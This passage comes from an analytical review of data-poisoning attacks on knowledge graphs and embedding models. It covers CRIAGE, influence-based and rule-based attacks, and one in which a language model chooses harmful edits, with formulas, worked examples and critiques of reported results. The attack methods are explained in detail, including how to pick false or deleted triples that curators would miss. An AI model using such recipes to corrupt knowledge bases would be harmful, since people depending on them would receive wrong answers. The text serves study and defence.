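To check whether the attack affected other answers, Pokharel and colleagues calculated F1 scores for questions they had not targeted. The scores were 0.985 with three deletions, 0.981 with five and 0.978 with seven. They probably compare the system's answers before and after the attack, or cover only questions it had answered correctly, because they are far higher than the scores reported for MST5 elsewhere. Srivastava and colleagues' best F1 for MST5 on English questions was 0.42 on one standard test and 0.53 on another. Either way, the attack changed few other answers in the test set, which is unsurprising for a few deletions around one entity. A user who asked about Irène's parents could still be affected by the missing facts.

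The researchers also tested how much seven deletions changed three measures of how central entities are in the graph. PageRank, which depends on how many well-linked entities link to a given one, changed by about 0.002. Betweenness, which measures how often an entity lies on the shortest path between two others, changed by about 0.0003. Eigenvector centrality, which is high for entities connected to other central entities, changed by about 0.053. Pokharel and colleagues conclude that the attack could escape standard checks of the graph's integrity. But DBpedia has about 1.3 billion triples and Wikidata about 15 billion, so seven deletions could hardly alter either graph's overall shape. A simple comparison of two versions of the graph would reveal all seven.

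### Why did the two graphs differ?

The attack changed the answers to 33.3 percent of questions on DBpedia and 11.4 percent on Wikidata, but the totals for all failures are much closer, at about 70 and 60 percent. If those totals also come from the runs with seven deletions, about 37 percent of questions lost all their answers on DBpedia and about 49 percent on Wikidata. The attack therefore disrupted most questions on both graphs, and on Wikidata the disrupted questions usually returned no answer. That is safer for users than a wrong answer, but it hardly supports the paper's conclusion that Wikidata is "inherently robust".

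Pokharel and colleagues attribute the gap partly to Wikidata's redundancy and more standardised relations. They describe DBpedia as sparser and flatter, though they also call Wikidata sparse in their conclusion. Redundancy could reasonably explain part of the gap, because each separate path to an answer raises that answer's resilience. This fits the somewhat larger share of questions that survived unchanged on Wikidata, about 40 percent against 30 percent on DBpedia, but the researchers did not count the paths.

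They also argue that Wikidata's more complex queries often keep a question answerable. This is harder to accept, because longer queries should lead to more empty answers, and that seems to be what happened. *QALD-9-plus* (Perevalov, Usbeck and colleagues, 2022) gives the example "When did Finland join the EU?", which needs one triple on DBpedia but three on Wikidata, where the membership is a separate node with its own links to Finland, the EU and the date. Deleting any of the three breaks the match. LoSA would have skipped this question because its answer is a date, but Wikidata can store facts about entities in the same way.

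The comparison also involved differences beyond the graphs. Srivastava and colleagues trained MST5 on queries for Wikidata, so using it on DBpedia probably required retraining or some other adaptation. The DBpedia queries may also have returned longer lists, which would give the attack more chances to shorten an answer without emptying it. A fairer comparison would use only questions that the system answers correctly on both graphs, and would count shortened, empty and false answers separately.

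## How do false triples shift the predictions of an embedding model?

A false fact changes the answer to a formal query only if it matches one of the query's conditions. In an embedding model, it can also affect other predictions, because all triples about an entity share that entity's vector, and training adjusts the vector to fit all of them, including the false one. Zhao and colleagues note that most earlier research on poisoning knowledge graphs concerned embedding models.

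### Scores and training

Three scoring functions appear in most of the attack papers. Let h, r and t be the vectors of the head, relation and tail, with entries hᵢ, rᵢ and tᵢ.

- TransE: score = −‖h + r − t‖
- DistMult: score = Σ hᵢ rᵢ tᵢ
- ComplEx: score = Re(Σ hᵢ rᵢ t̄ᵢ)

*Translating Embeddings for Modeling Multi-relational Data* (Bordes, Usunier and colleagues, 2013) introduced TransE, which treats a relation as a step from head to tail. The head's vector plus the relation's vector should land close to the tail's vector, and the closer it lands, the higher the score. DistMult, described in *Embedding Entities and Relations for Learning and Inference in Knowledge Bases* (Yang, Yih and colleagues, 2014), multiplies the three vectors entry by entry and adds up the products. Swapping head and tail does not change the sum, so DistMult gives (Paris, capital of, France) and (France, capital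 of, Paris) the same score. *Complex Embeddings for Simple Link Prediction* (Trouillon, Welbl and colleagues, 2016) solved this problem with ComplEx, a model that uses complex numbers. ComplEx flips the sign of the imaginary part of each tail entry (the bar over tᵢ), which makes the order of the entities matter, and keeps only the real part of the sum (Re).

Training starts from random vectors. Because the graph lists only facts that are supposed to be true, the training program makes false ones by replacing the head or tail of a listed triple with a random entity. It then adjusts the vectors so that the listed triples score higher than these corrupted ones. For TransE, Bordes and colleagues minimise the sum of

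max(0, γ + d(h + r, t) − d(h′ + r, t′))

where d is the distance, h′ and t′ belong to the corrupted triple, and γ is a margin. Once a listed triple beats its corrupted version by at least γ, the pair adds nothing to the sum. Trouillon and colleagues use a different formula with the same purpose. In both cases, training treats an injected triple as true, like everything else in the graph.

### One false fact in one dimension

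Suppose each vector is a single number, the relation "filmed in" is 1, and the tails stay fixed. The graph lists two filming locations for *Manchester by the Sea*, Manchester and Gloucester, both at position 1. If training minimises the sum of the squared distances (h + 1 − t)², the film ends up at

h = (average position of the tails) − 1 = 0

To predict another location, the model ranks entities by their distance from h + 1 = 1. Salem, a real location that the graph lacks, is at 1 and ranks first. Reykjavik is much farther away, at 2.4.

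Now an attacker adds (Manchester by the Sea, filmed in, London), with London at 4. The average position of the tails rises to (1 + 1 + 4)/3 = 2, the film moves to 1, and the prediction moves to 2.

| True facts | Injected facts | Prediction | Distance to Salem | Distance to Reykjavik | Ranked higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1.4 | Salem |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.4 | Reykjavik |
| 10 | 1 | 1.27 | 0.27 | 1.13 | Salem |

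Reykjavik now ranks above Salem, although no triple links Reykjavik to the film. It also ranks above London, which is at a distance of 2 from the prediction. An attacker can therefore promote a wrong answer without writing it into the graph, and a curator who checked the triples about Reykjavik would find nothing wrong.

With ten true facts, the same false fact moves the film only to 0.27, and Salem still ranks first. In general, with n true facts at position 1, the shift is 3/(n + 1). Reykjavik ranks above Salem once the prediction passes 1.7, the midpoint between them, so one false fact is enough against up to three true ones. Against ten, the attacker would need four false facts with tails at 4.

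In real training, the tails and relations move too, the corrupted triples push vectors apart, and a vector often has 50 to 200 entries. The result in the example also depends on using squared distance. With plain distance, the best position for the film would depend on the median of the tails instead of their average, and one outlier among three facts would not move it at all. The example therefore helps explain why true facts dilute a false one, but it can't be used to estimate the size of the shift in a real model.

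### Finding a harmful shift

On a real graph, the attacker has to find a triple that has the same effect as the London one in the example. Retraining the model for every candidate would take far too long, so researchers estimate the effect of each edit from the already trained model.

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2019), in *Data Poisoning Attack against Knowledge Graph Embedding*, begin with the vector they want to move. To make a true fact (h, r, t) look less plausible, they calculate which small movement of the head would lower its score fastest:

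ε* = −ε × ∂f(h, r, t)/∂h

Here f is the scoring function and ε sets the size of the step. They then rate each possible edit by whether it would help to cause this shift:

benefit of adding (h, r′, t′) = λ₂ f(h + ε*, r′, t′) − λ₃ f(h, r′, t′)
benefit of deleting (h, r′, t′) = f(h, r′, t′) − λ₁ f(h + ε*, r′, t′)

The λs are weights. A triple is worth adding if it would fit better after the shift, and worth deleting if it fits well now but would fit badly afterwards. The program makes the edits with the highest benefits, up to the budget.

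Suppose the harmful shift for the film is 0.5 to the right, the score is the negative squared distance, and all weights are 1. The shift would raise the score of the London triple from −9 to −6.25, a gain of 2.75. The score of the Reykjavik triple would rise from −1.96 to −0.81, a gain of 1.15, so the program would choose London.

Because a curator might check the facts about the film, Zhang and colleagues also designed an indirect attack, which edits facts about entities a few hops away. For each path to the head, the program works backwards. It calculates which shift of the neighbouring entity would best pull the head in the harmful direction, and then which edits would shift the neighbour that way. Entities with many facts are hard to move, so the program subtracts a penalty for paths that run through them:

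indirect benefit = benefit at the far end of the path − λ log(average number of facts per entity on the path + largest such number)

Zhang and colleagues tested the attacks on 100 random true facts from each of two standard graphs. FB15k is an extract of Freebase with 14,951 entities, and WN18 is an extract of WordNet, a database of word meanings, with 40,943 entities. The models were TransE, TransR, which compares entities in a separate space for each relation, and RESCAL, which represents each relation as a matrix. They made the edits for all targets at once and then retrained the models. The table shows the MRR of the true answers.

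| Graph | Attack | Edits per target | TransE | TransR | RESCAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FB15k | None | 0 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| | Direct adding | 8 | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| | Direct deleting | 4 | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| | Indirect adding | 60 | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| | Indirect deleting | 20 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.16 |
| WN18 | None | 0 | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.41 |
| | Direct adding | 6 | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.30 |
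| | Direct deleting | 1 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| | Indirect adding | 20 | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| | Indirect deleting | 5 | 0.35 | 0.41 | 0.38 |

On WN18, one well-chosen deletion did more damage than six well-chosen additions. Additions had little effect on FB15k, where entities have more facts on average. Eight random additions lowered TransE's MRR there to 0.24, the same as eight chosen ones. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models are "quite vulnerable", which is fair for WN18 but too strong for additions to FB15k. The indirect attack needed 60 additions per target on FB15k to do about as much damage as eight direct ones.

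The same calculation can help explain a prediction, because a fact whose removal would weaken the prediction is probably one of the reasons for it. *Unifying Post-hoc Explanations of Knowledge Graph Completions* (2025) includes Zhang and colleagues' method among its explanation techniques.

### Estimating the effect of one edit

Pezeshkpour, Tian and Singh (2019), in *Investigating Robustness and Interpretability of Link Prediction via Adversarial Modifications*, estimate how much a single edit would change the target's score. Their method, CRIAGE, covers DistMult and ConvE, which uses a small neural network. Both models combine the head and relation into one vector, z, and then multiply it by the tail's vector. In DistMult, the entries of z are hᵢrᵢ.

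To keep the calculation manageable, Pezeshkpour and colleagues consider only edits that share the target's tail, and assume that only the tail's vector will move. If z′ combines the head and relation of the injected triple, the target's score changes by about

Δ = (1 − p) zᵀ (H + p(1 − p) z′z′ᵀ)⁻¹ z′

where p is the probability that the model already gives to the injected triple. H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss with respect to the tail's vector, and shows how firmly the existing facts hold that vector in place. The formula comes from the fact that the slope of the loss must be zero again after retraining, which determines roughly how far the vector has to move.

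A triple has a larger effect when the model assigns it a low probability, because 1 − p is larger. A tail with many facts moves less because H is larger, just as the film moved less when it had more true facts. To lower the target's score, the attacker needs a negative Δ, which usually means a z′ that points away from z.

To check the estimate, they retrained DistMult for every candidate edit on two tiny graphs, Nations with 14 entities and Kinship with 104. For additions, the estimated and true rankings of the candidates had a correlation of 0.95 on Nations and 0.99 on Kinship, where 1 would mean identical rankings. These results are encouraging, but the vectors had only ten entries, and the correlations are averages over ten targets.

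Testing every possible false fact is harder on larger graphs. On YAGO3-10, a general graph with 123,170 entities, there are about 4.5 million ways to add a fact with a given tail. CRIAGE therefore searches for the most harmful vector z′ and uses a neural network, the decoder, to convert it into a head and a relation. The decoder recovered both for 89.5 to 98 percent of test pairs, but the vectors in that test came from real pairs. It may do worse on a vector from the search that corresponds to no real pair.

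The main experiment injected one false fact per target and measured Hits@1, in percent. A repeat of the experiment used 100 facts that the model ranked first by the smallest margins.

| Targets | Attack | DistMult, YAGO3-10 | ConvE, YAGO3-10 | DistMult, WN18 | ConvE, WN18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All test facts | None | 37.0 | 41.2 | 93.1 | 93.3 |
| | Random | 34.9 | 38.4 | 91.1 | 90.1 |
| | CRIAGE | 26.9 | 31.9 | 77.9 | 79.1 |
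| Close calls | None | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| | Random | 87.6 | 83.0 | 90.4 | 89.7 |
| | CRIAGE | 49.3 | 54.8 | 72.7 | 78.4 |

The CRIAGE rows show the best variant, which estimates for each target whether to lower the true answer's score or raise that of its closest false rival. When each strategy was used alone, raising the rival's score reduced Hits@1 more than lowering the true answer's score did. Pezeshkpour and colleagues suggest that a false fact's score is easier to change because the graph contains no evidence for the fact.

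The largest drop, 50.7 percentage points, comes from the close calls. That figure applies to an attacker who can choose which answer to falsify, but an attacker targeting a particular question should expect results closer to those for all test facts.

The injected facts are often absurd. To attack the fact that the footballer Quincy Promes was born in Amsterdam, CRIAGE selected (Gmina Krzeszyce, has gender, Amsterdam), which makes Amsterdam the gender of a Polish municipality. Such triples work by making the tail look like a different type of thing, and a simple type check would catch many of them.

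Pezeshkpour and colleagues also used their estimate to look for errors. They planted one random false triple next to each of 100 facts, then picked the neighbour with the least estimated influence on each fact. The method found the planted triple in 42 to 55 percent of cases, compared with about 20 percent for a random pick. It would probably work much worse against a deliberate attack, because an attacker chooses triples that have a lot of influence.

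### Starting from the influential facts

Bhardwaj, Kelleher and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks on Knowledge Graph Embeddings via Instance Attribution Methods*, look for the existing facts that a prediction depends on most. Instance attribution means tracing a model's prediction back to individual pieces of its training data. For a target a and a triple b that shares an entity with it, they compare three kinds of measure:

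similarity = cos(v(a), v(b))
gradient similarity = cos(g(a), g(b))
influence function = g(a)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(b)

For DistMult, v lists the products hᵢrᵢtᵢ before the model adds them up. The gradient g shows how the loss for a triple changes with the model's parameters, so two triples with similar gradients move the parameters in similar directions during training. The influence function also accounts for how strongly the rest of the data constrains the parameters. Its matrix H covers the whole model, whereas CRIAGE uses only the part for one entity. Bhardwaj and colleagues also tried the similarity measures with a dot product or a distance instead of the cosine.

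The attacker can either delete the most influential triple or add an altered copy of it. The copy keeps the relation and the entity shared with the target, but replaces the other entity with the one whose vector is least similar to the original's. If the model predicts Salem mainly because the film was shot in Gloucester, the injected triple would give the film a location as unlike Gloucester as possible. This method is also much faster than searching every possible triple, because the program only compares entities.

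The experiments made one edit per target in WN18RR and FB15k-237, newer versions of WN18 and FB15k. For each model, the targets were 100 test facts that it had ranked first, so the MRR before the attack was 1. TransE on WN18RR had only 15 such facts. The table compares the best attribution method for each model with a random edit next to the target.

| Graph | Model | Random deletion | Chosen deletion | Random addition | Chosen addition |
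|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WN18RR | DistMult | 0.87 | 0.25 | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| | ComplEx | 0.85 | 0.28 | 0.97 | 0.86 |
| | ConvE | 0.82 | 0.17 | 0.99 | 0.88 |
| | TransE | 0.82 | 0.56 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| FB15k-237 | DistMult | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| | ComplEx | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| | ConvE | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| | TransE | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.71 |

Bhardwaj and colleagues report that their attacks increase the damage to MRR "by up to 62% over the baselines", but they don't say which comparison produced that figure. It may come from DistMult on WN18RR, where a chosen deletion lowered the MRR by 75 percent and a random one by 13 percent, a gap of 62 percentage points. For additions, the gap was never larger than about 11 points.

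On FB15k-237, the raw drop in MRR overstates the effect of chosen false triples. Adding random triples anywhere in the graph, one per target, lowered DistMult's MRR from 1 to 0.66, although 100 random triples among 272,115 should hardly matter. This is probably because the targets were facts that one trained model had ranked first, and a retrained model would have missed some of them anyway. Random edits are therefore a better baseline than the original score of 1. Against that baseline, a chosen addition lowered MRR by only 0.03 to 0.06 on FB15k-237, and by about 0.1 on WN18RR for every model except TransE.

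The simplest measures often worked as well as the influence function. For DistMult on WN18RR, choosing deletions for all 100 targets took about 0.07 seconds with cosine similarity and 79 minutes with the influence function, and the deletions chosen by cosine similarity did slightly more damage. For ConvE, however, cosine similarity between triples left the MRR at 0.87, while the best gradient method lowered it to 0.17.

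### Why deletions do more damage

In *LLMAtKGE*, Li, Yao and colleagues (2025) repeated some of these attacks on the same four models and two graphs, using targets that all four models ranked first. For DistMult on WN18RR, the influence function lowered the MRR to 0.30 with one deletion but only to 0.88 with one addition, much like the earlier results. On FB15k-237, the influence function's additions did slightly less damage than random ones for DistMult, ComplEx and TransE.

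Bhardwaj and colleagues lowered ConvE's MRR on WN18RR to 0.22 with influence-function deletions, but when Li and colleagues tested the method, the MRR stayed at 0.86, the same as with random deletions. The method's effect apparently depends a good deal on the implementation or the choice of targets.

An example from Li and colleagues suggests why deletions work so well on WN18RR. The target triple links "feverish" to "pyrexia", the medical word for fever, as a related form, and the training data contain the same fact in reverse. DistMult gives both directions the same score, so the reverse triple is effectively a copy of the answer. An attacker can delete that copy, whereas a single injected triple would have to outweigh it. The gap between deletion and injection should be smaller in graphs with fewer such pairs.

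The effect of a false triple also depends on the number of neighbouring facts. Bhardwaj and colleagues found that targets had many more neighbouring triples in FB15k-237 than in WN18RR, and they suggest that predictions in FB15k-237 depend on groups of facts instead of one or two. This agrees with the one-dimensional example, where ten true facts protected the answer. It also fits *Performance Evaluation of Knowledge Graph Embedding Approaches under Non-adversarial Attacks*, in which Kapoor, Sharma and colleagues (2024) found that changes to the graph not designed as attacks had little effect on five embedding models.

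All these experiments measure how far true answers fall, not how often a particular wrong answer reaches first place.

### Access to the model

Zhang et al., Pezeshkpour et al., and Bhardwaj et al. all assume a white-box attacker, who knows the type of model and can read its trained vectors but changes only the graph. The similarity measures that take the least computation need only this access. CRIAGE and the influence function also need the training loss and the triples used to compute it, because they use second derivatives.

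As with the attack on the medical graph, an outsider could train a similar model on public data. But the experiments provide little evidence of how well that would work, because the researchers chose their edits using the same model they then attacked.

Black-box methods avoid the problem by choosing edits from the graph's patterns and rules. Li and colleagues' black-box method uses a language model to choose them. Their deletions lowered DistMult's MRR on WN18RR to 0.21, further than the influence function did with full access to the model, but their additions lowered it only to 0.92.

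## How can an attacker use a graph's own patterns and rules?

Embedding models can predict facts that a graph lacks because they learn regularities among its relations. For example, if a graph records many marriages in both directions, a model learns to predict the second direction from the first. An attacker can therefore support a false fact without adding it, by adding triples from which the model would infer it.

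### Symmetry, inversion and composition

Bhardwaj and colleagues, who also developed the influence-based attacks above, use three such regularities in *Poisoning Knowledge Graph Embeddings via Relation Inference Patterns*. Each is a rule that leads from one or two facts to another:

- Symmetry: (x, r, y) ⇒ (y, r, x)
- Inversion: (x, r′, y) ⇒ (y, r, x)
- Composition: (x, r₁, z) and (z, r₂, y) ⇒ (x, r, y)

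They use "decoy" to mean the false fact that the attacker promotes. Suppose the decoy is (Marie Curie, married to, Ernest Rutherford). "Married to" is symmetric, so the attacker adds (Ernest Rutherford, married to, Marie Curie) and leaves the model to infer the decoy.

An attacker can use inversion with the decoy (Manchester by the Sea, filmed in, London). If the graph also has the opposite relation, "filming location of", the attacker can add (London, filming location of, Manchester by the Sea).

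For composition, suppose that "filmed in" followed by "located in" usually leads to a film's "country of filming". The decoy (Manchester by the Sea, country of filming, United Kingdom) then needs two supporting triples, (Manchester by the Sea, filmed in, Manchester) and (Manchester, located in, United Kingdom). The first is true and already in the graph, so the attacker adds only the second. This is much like the false edge in the original Manchester example, except that the system there followed the false path, while the model here has learned that such a path predicts a separate relation. MaSS, an attack covered later, also uses supporting paths.

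These patterns show up in the vectors. TransE treats a relation as a step, so the steps of two inverse relations cancel out and the steps of a composition add up:

inversion: r + r′ ≈ 0
composition: r₁ + r₂ ≈ r

In one dimension, let the film be at 0, "filmed in" be 1, "located in" be 2 and "country of filming" be 3. Manchester is then at 1. The injected triple pulls United Kingdom towards 1 + 2 = 3, which is the position the model predicts for the film's country of filming. For models that multiply vectors, such as DistMult, Bhardwaj and colleagues use products instead of sums.

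### Choosing the decoy

The attack starts from a true fact that the model predicts well. It is meant to lower that fact's rank by raising the rank of a decoy, which has a different entity at one end. The program picks one decoy for each end.

The attack may not add the decoy itself, because of how researchers usually score link prediction. Before they rank the candidates, they remove every other answer already in the data, so that a model isn't penalized for ranking Gloucester above Salem. They would also remove an injected decoy, so it could no longer push the true answer down.

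The program first chooses the relations. For symmetry, it reuses the true fact's relation. For inversion, it looks for the relation whose vector comes closest to cancelling the vector of the true fact's relation. For composition, it tries every pair of relations.

Bhardwaj and colleagues then compare three ways of choosing the decoy's entity. One takes the entity ranked just below the right answer, since it has the least ground to make up. Another takes the entity whose vector is least similar to that of the right answer. The last looks for the decoy that most clearly breaks the rule at present. It converts the model's scores into truth values between 0 and 1. If p is the value of the supporting triple (or the product of two values, for composition) and c is the value of the decoy, then

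truth of the rule = 1 − p(1 − c)

If the model scores the support's plausibility at p = 0.9 and the decoy's at c = 0.1, the result is 0.19. The program picks the decoy with the lowest result.

Composition also needs an entity for the middle of the path, and the program picks the one with the highest result. This looks like a flaw because, for a given decoy, the formula is highest when p is lowest, so it favours the least plausible supporting triples. Bhardwaj and colleagues write that this step could be better.

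### Why symmetry worked best

The targets were test facts that a model had ranked in its top ten, about 1,200 to 1,400 per model on WN18RR and 3,300 to 5,400 on FB15k-237. The symmetry and inversion attacks can add two triples per target, and the composition attack can add four. Even two per target adds up to roughly 3 percent of WN18RR, which is not a small change to the graph. The table shows the targets' MRR after retraining, using the best way of choosing decoys in each case. The earlier attacks are CRIAGE and those of Zhang and colleagues.

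| Graph | Model | No attack | Best earlier attack | Symmetry | Inversion | Composition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WN18RR | DistMult | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.57 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| | ComplEx | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.56 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| | ConvE | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| | TransE | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.53 |
| FB15k-237 | DistMult | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| | ComplEx | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.55 |
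| | ConvE | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| | TransE | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.63 |

Symmetry did the most damage in all eight cases, though in two of them it only tied with an earlier attack after rounding. DistMult ignores direction, so adding the reverse of the decoy has the same effect as adding the decoy, and the scoring procedure does not remove it. Bhardwaj and colleagues extend this explanation to ComplEx and ConvE, which they say score the two directions at least similarly. The explanation is less convincing for ComplEx, which is designed to be able to distinguish them. In TransE, the reversed triple moves the vector of the entity that the decoy shares with the true fact, which also lowers the true fact's score.

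Inversion probably did poorly because the makers of both test graphs had removed inverse relations, so the models had few inverse patterns to learn. On the older WN18, which still has them, inversion was the most effective attack on ComplEx and lowered its MRR from 0.99 to 0.84. Symmetry remained the most effective attack on the other three models.

The composition attack backfired on TransE. On WN18RR, it raised the targets' MRR from 0.36 to 0.53, and the decoys also ranked higher. Bhardwaj and colleagues suggest that WN18RR contains no compositions of its own, so TransE learned a pattern from the added ones that improved its predictions in general.

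### Attacking the rules of the whole graph

*Untargeted Adversarial Attack on Knowledge Graph Embeddings* (2024) assumes an attacker who has only the graph and doesn't know the answering model or the facts it will have to predict. The attacker tries to make predictions worse in general by damaging the graph's rules.

A program called NCRL first learns the rules. It follows random paths through the graph and repeatedly merges two neighbouring relations into one, until a single relation represents the whole path. For example, it might learn that "born in" followed by "located in" implies "born in", because someone born in a city was also born in its country. Each rule gets a confidence value.

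For deletions, the attack takes the 50 most trusted rules for each relation and finds the triples that they correctly predict. It scores each triple's importance by combining the confidence of the rules that predict it, then deletes the most important triples. For example, if it deletes many people's countries of birth but keeps their cities of birth, a rule that predicts country of birth from city of birth looks unreliable, because its conditions often hold without its conclusion.

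For additions, the program takes the ten least trusted rules for each relation and makes them worse by swapping one of their relations for another. A random swap could produce a rule that never applies, such as one that needs something to be both a place and a job. The program therefore picks the relation that most often occurs at the same entities:

correlation of r with r′ = (entities that have both r and r′) / (entities that have r)

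It then applies the corrupted rules to the graph and injects some of the false facts they produce. For example, a corrupted rule might list the country where people studied as their country of birth, which would make the Canadian film director James Cameron an American by birth.

The researchers tested seven models. R-GCN and CompGCN are graph neural networks, which combine each entity's vector with those of its neighbours. RNNLogic and NCRL predict with learned rules. The table shows Hits@10, in percent, for all test facts after the attacker had deleted or added triples. The number of triples changed was 10 percent of the number in the graph, or about 27,200 on FB15k-237 and 8,700 on WN18RR.

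| Graph | Model | No attack | Random deletion | Rule-based deletion | Random addition | Rule-based addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FB15k-237 | TransE | 48.2 | 45.4 | 44.8 | 44.3 | 42.3 |
| | DistMult | 40.4 | 38.5 | 37.5 | 40.9 | 38.3 |
| | ComplEx | 43.0 | 41.0 | 40.2 | 43.7 | 41.3 |
| | R-GCN | 42.7 | 40.4 | 39.7 | 39.8 | 40.3 |
| | CompGCN | 53.3 | 49.4 | 49.2 | 52.6 | 53.0 |
| | RNNLogic | 48.5 | 45.3 | 38.1 | 47.9 | 47.5 |
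| | NCRL | 54.1 | 54.0 | 48.4 | 49.9 | 49.2 |
| WN18RR | TransE | 49.9 | 45.2 | 42.4 | 47.1 | 43.2 |
| | DistMult | 52.9 | 48.3 | 44.9 | 51.6 | 47.7 |
| | ComplEx | 55.8 | 51.2 | 47.4 | 54.5 | 52.4 |
| | R-GCN | 42.5 | 38.9 | 35.5 | 41.8 | 42.7 |
| | CompGCN | 53.8 | 48.4 | 44.3 | 51.6 | 52.9 |
| | RNNLogic | 52.5 | 46.6 | 36.3 | 50.0 | 42.7 |
| | NCRL | 60.9 | 63.1 | 61.1 | 53.0 | 43.7 |

Adding false facts had surprisingly little effect on some models. About 27,000 of them lowered CompGCN's score on FB15k-237 by 0.3 percentage points, and R-GCN's score on WN18RR rose slightly. Additions hurt NCRL most, lowering its score on WN18RR from 60.9 to 43.7 percent, but the attacker had used NCRL itself to find the rules. With rules from RNNLogic, NCRL's score still fell to 48.0 percent, so using NCRL to find the rules explains only part of the drop.

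Hits@10 also captures only part of the damage. For DistMult on WN18RR, the rule-based additions lowered Hits@10 by about a tenth but MRR by 38 percent, from 0.393 to 0.244. Many right answers probably lost first place but stayed in the top ten. Swapping relations at random left MRR at 0.399, so corrupting the rules carefully made a large difference here.

The researchers also varied the share of changed triples from 5 to 25 percent. Most models withstood additions better than deletions at every share, though TransE on FB15k-237 was an exception. R-GCN withstood additions best but got sharply worse as deletions increased. RNNLogic on WN18RR lost accuracy after a small share of additions but lost little more as the share grew.

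### How much worse than chance?

Random edits are again the baseline for judging these attacks. Kapoor and colleagues measured the effect of such edits in the 2024 preprint mentioned above, an earlier version of *Robustness Evaluation of Knowledge Graph Embedding Models Under Non-targeted Attacks* (2025). They randomly replaced the head or the relation in a share of the training examples and tested five models on five graphs. On four of the graphs, nearly all models performed clearly worse once the share reached 32 percent. On FB15k-237, MuRE and Keci were already noticeably worse at 8 percent. On NELL-995-h100, a graph of facts that software extracted from the web, the edits had little or no effect, and small numbers of them improved some models, perhaps by preventing them from fitting the training data too closely.

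Their test was probably milder than real poisoning because it appears to draw new errors for each batch of training examples. A true fact that is corrupted in one round can be correct in the next, whereas an injected triple is wrong every time.

Kapoor and colleagues also flipped the training labels. This did far more damage, but it is weak evidence of what a few false facts can do, because flipping one set of labels on WN18RR marks almost every entity as a correct answer. That is like adding more than 40,000 false triples to a graph of about 87,000. A third attack altered the vectors directly, which requires access to the model, not just the graph.

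Some of the same researchers have since tested whether corrupting selected triples does more damage than corrupting random ones. In *When Confidence Turns Against You*, Memariani, Sharma and colleagues sort the training triples into ten equal bands by a model's plausibility scores, then corrupt triples from one band at a time. With 6 percent of the triples corrupted, the relative loss of MRR on FB15k-237 was 4.9 to 12.4 percent across eight models, compared with 4.4 to 9.3 percent for random choices. On WN18RR it was 13.0 to 44.5 percent, compared with 6.9 to 30.9 percent. The band results somewhat overstate the attack's strength, because they come from whichever band did the most damage, and an attacker would have to guess that band in advance. Each corruption also replaces a true triple with a false one, so the results do not isolate the effect of adding false triples.

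Memariani, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Mind The Margins*, tested deletions and additions separately on six models and reported the worst result from several ways of choosing triples. Deleting triples equal to 10 percent of the graph lowered MRR on WN18RR by 15 to 37 percent, while adding the same number lowered it by 1.5 to 14 percent. The most harmful additions were mostly triples that the model scored as implausible. Adding triples that it scored as highly plausible often improved its accuracy, possibly because some of them were true facts missing from the graph. An attacker may therefore have to compromise between causing general damage and making every false fact look plausible.

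### A language model chooses the edits

Rules can also guide an attack on a single prediction. Betz, Meilicke and Stuckenschmidt, in *Adversarial Explanations for Knowledge Graph Embeddings* (2022), use a rule learner to find the most confident explanation for a prediction, then delete or modify one of the triples in it. Their attack needs only the graph, but they report results on par with attacks that have full access to the model. A later black-box attack, PLM-Attack, uses a smaller language model to compare the text of triples.

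LLMAtKGE, the attack by Li and colleagues from October 2025, uses a large language model, Qwen3-8B, to make the choice. The model receives the target fact, a worked example, entity descriptions and a numbered list of candidates, and must pick one candidate and explain why.

The candidate list has to be short because even the direct neighbours of a fact in FB15k-237 can exceed the model's context limit. Long lists also led to "hesitation", in which the model went back and forth between options without settling. For deletions, a filter keeps the 3 to 30 neighbouring triples whose text is most similar to the target. For additions, the program replaces one entity in an influential triple with another that is two or three hops from the target and central to the graph. Taking the top 30 entities by each of three centrality measures, including PageRank, left about 46 candidates on WN18RR and 58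 on FB15k-237.

Text similarity can miss how the graph connects things. Li and colleagues give the example of the 20th United States Congress, whose name most resembles that of the 21st, although its own members would be more relevant. They therefore add information from several hops away. Starting with TransE vectors, they repeatedly mix each entity's vector with those of its neighbours:

H⁽ᵏ⁾ = Ã H⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾

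H holds the vectors of all entities, and Ã records which entities are linked, scaled by their number of links. After one round, an entity's vector reflects its neighbours; after two, it also reflects their neighbours, and so on. A small network learns how much weight to give each round and passes the result to the language model that filters the candidates. Li and colleagues train this language model to tell true triples from false ones. The model that makes the final choice receives this information only through the improved list of candidates.

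The explanations make the choice easier to follow. In the "feverish" example above, the model recommended deleting the reverse triple for the right reason, but it also rejected a true triple that classes pyrexia as a symptom, after reading the relation backwards. For the addition, it replaced "pyrexia" with "unfitness", on the grounds that "unfitness" belongs to a different adjective. This is plausible, but Li and colleagues did not test whether the embedding model failed for the reason given, so the explanations are best read as hypotheses about why an edit might work.

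The next table compares the black-box attacks when each adds one triple per target. All targets had an MRR of 1 before the attack. AnyBURL is the rule learner that Betz and colleagues' method uses.

| Graph | Model | Random | AnyBURL | PLM-Attack | LLMAtKGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WN18RR | DistMult | 0.97 | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| | ComplEx | 0.97 | 0.82 | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| | ConvE | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
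| | TransE | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| FB15k-237 | DistMult | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
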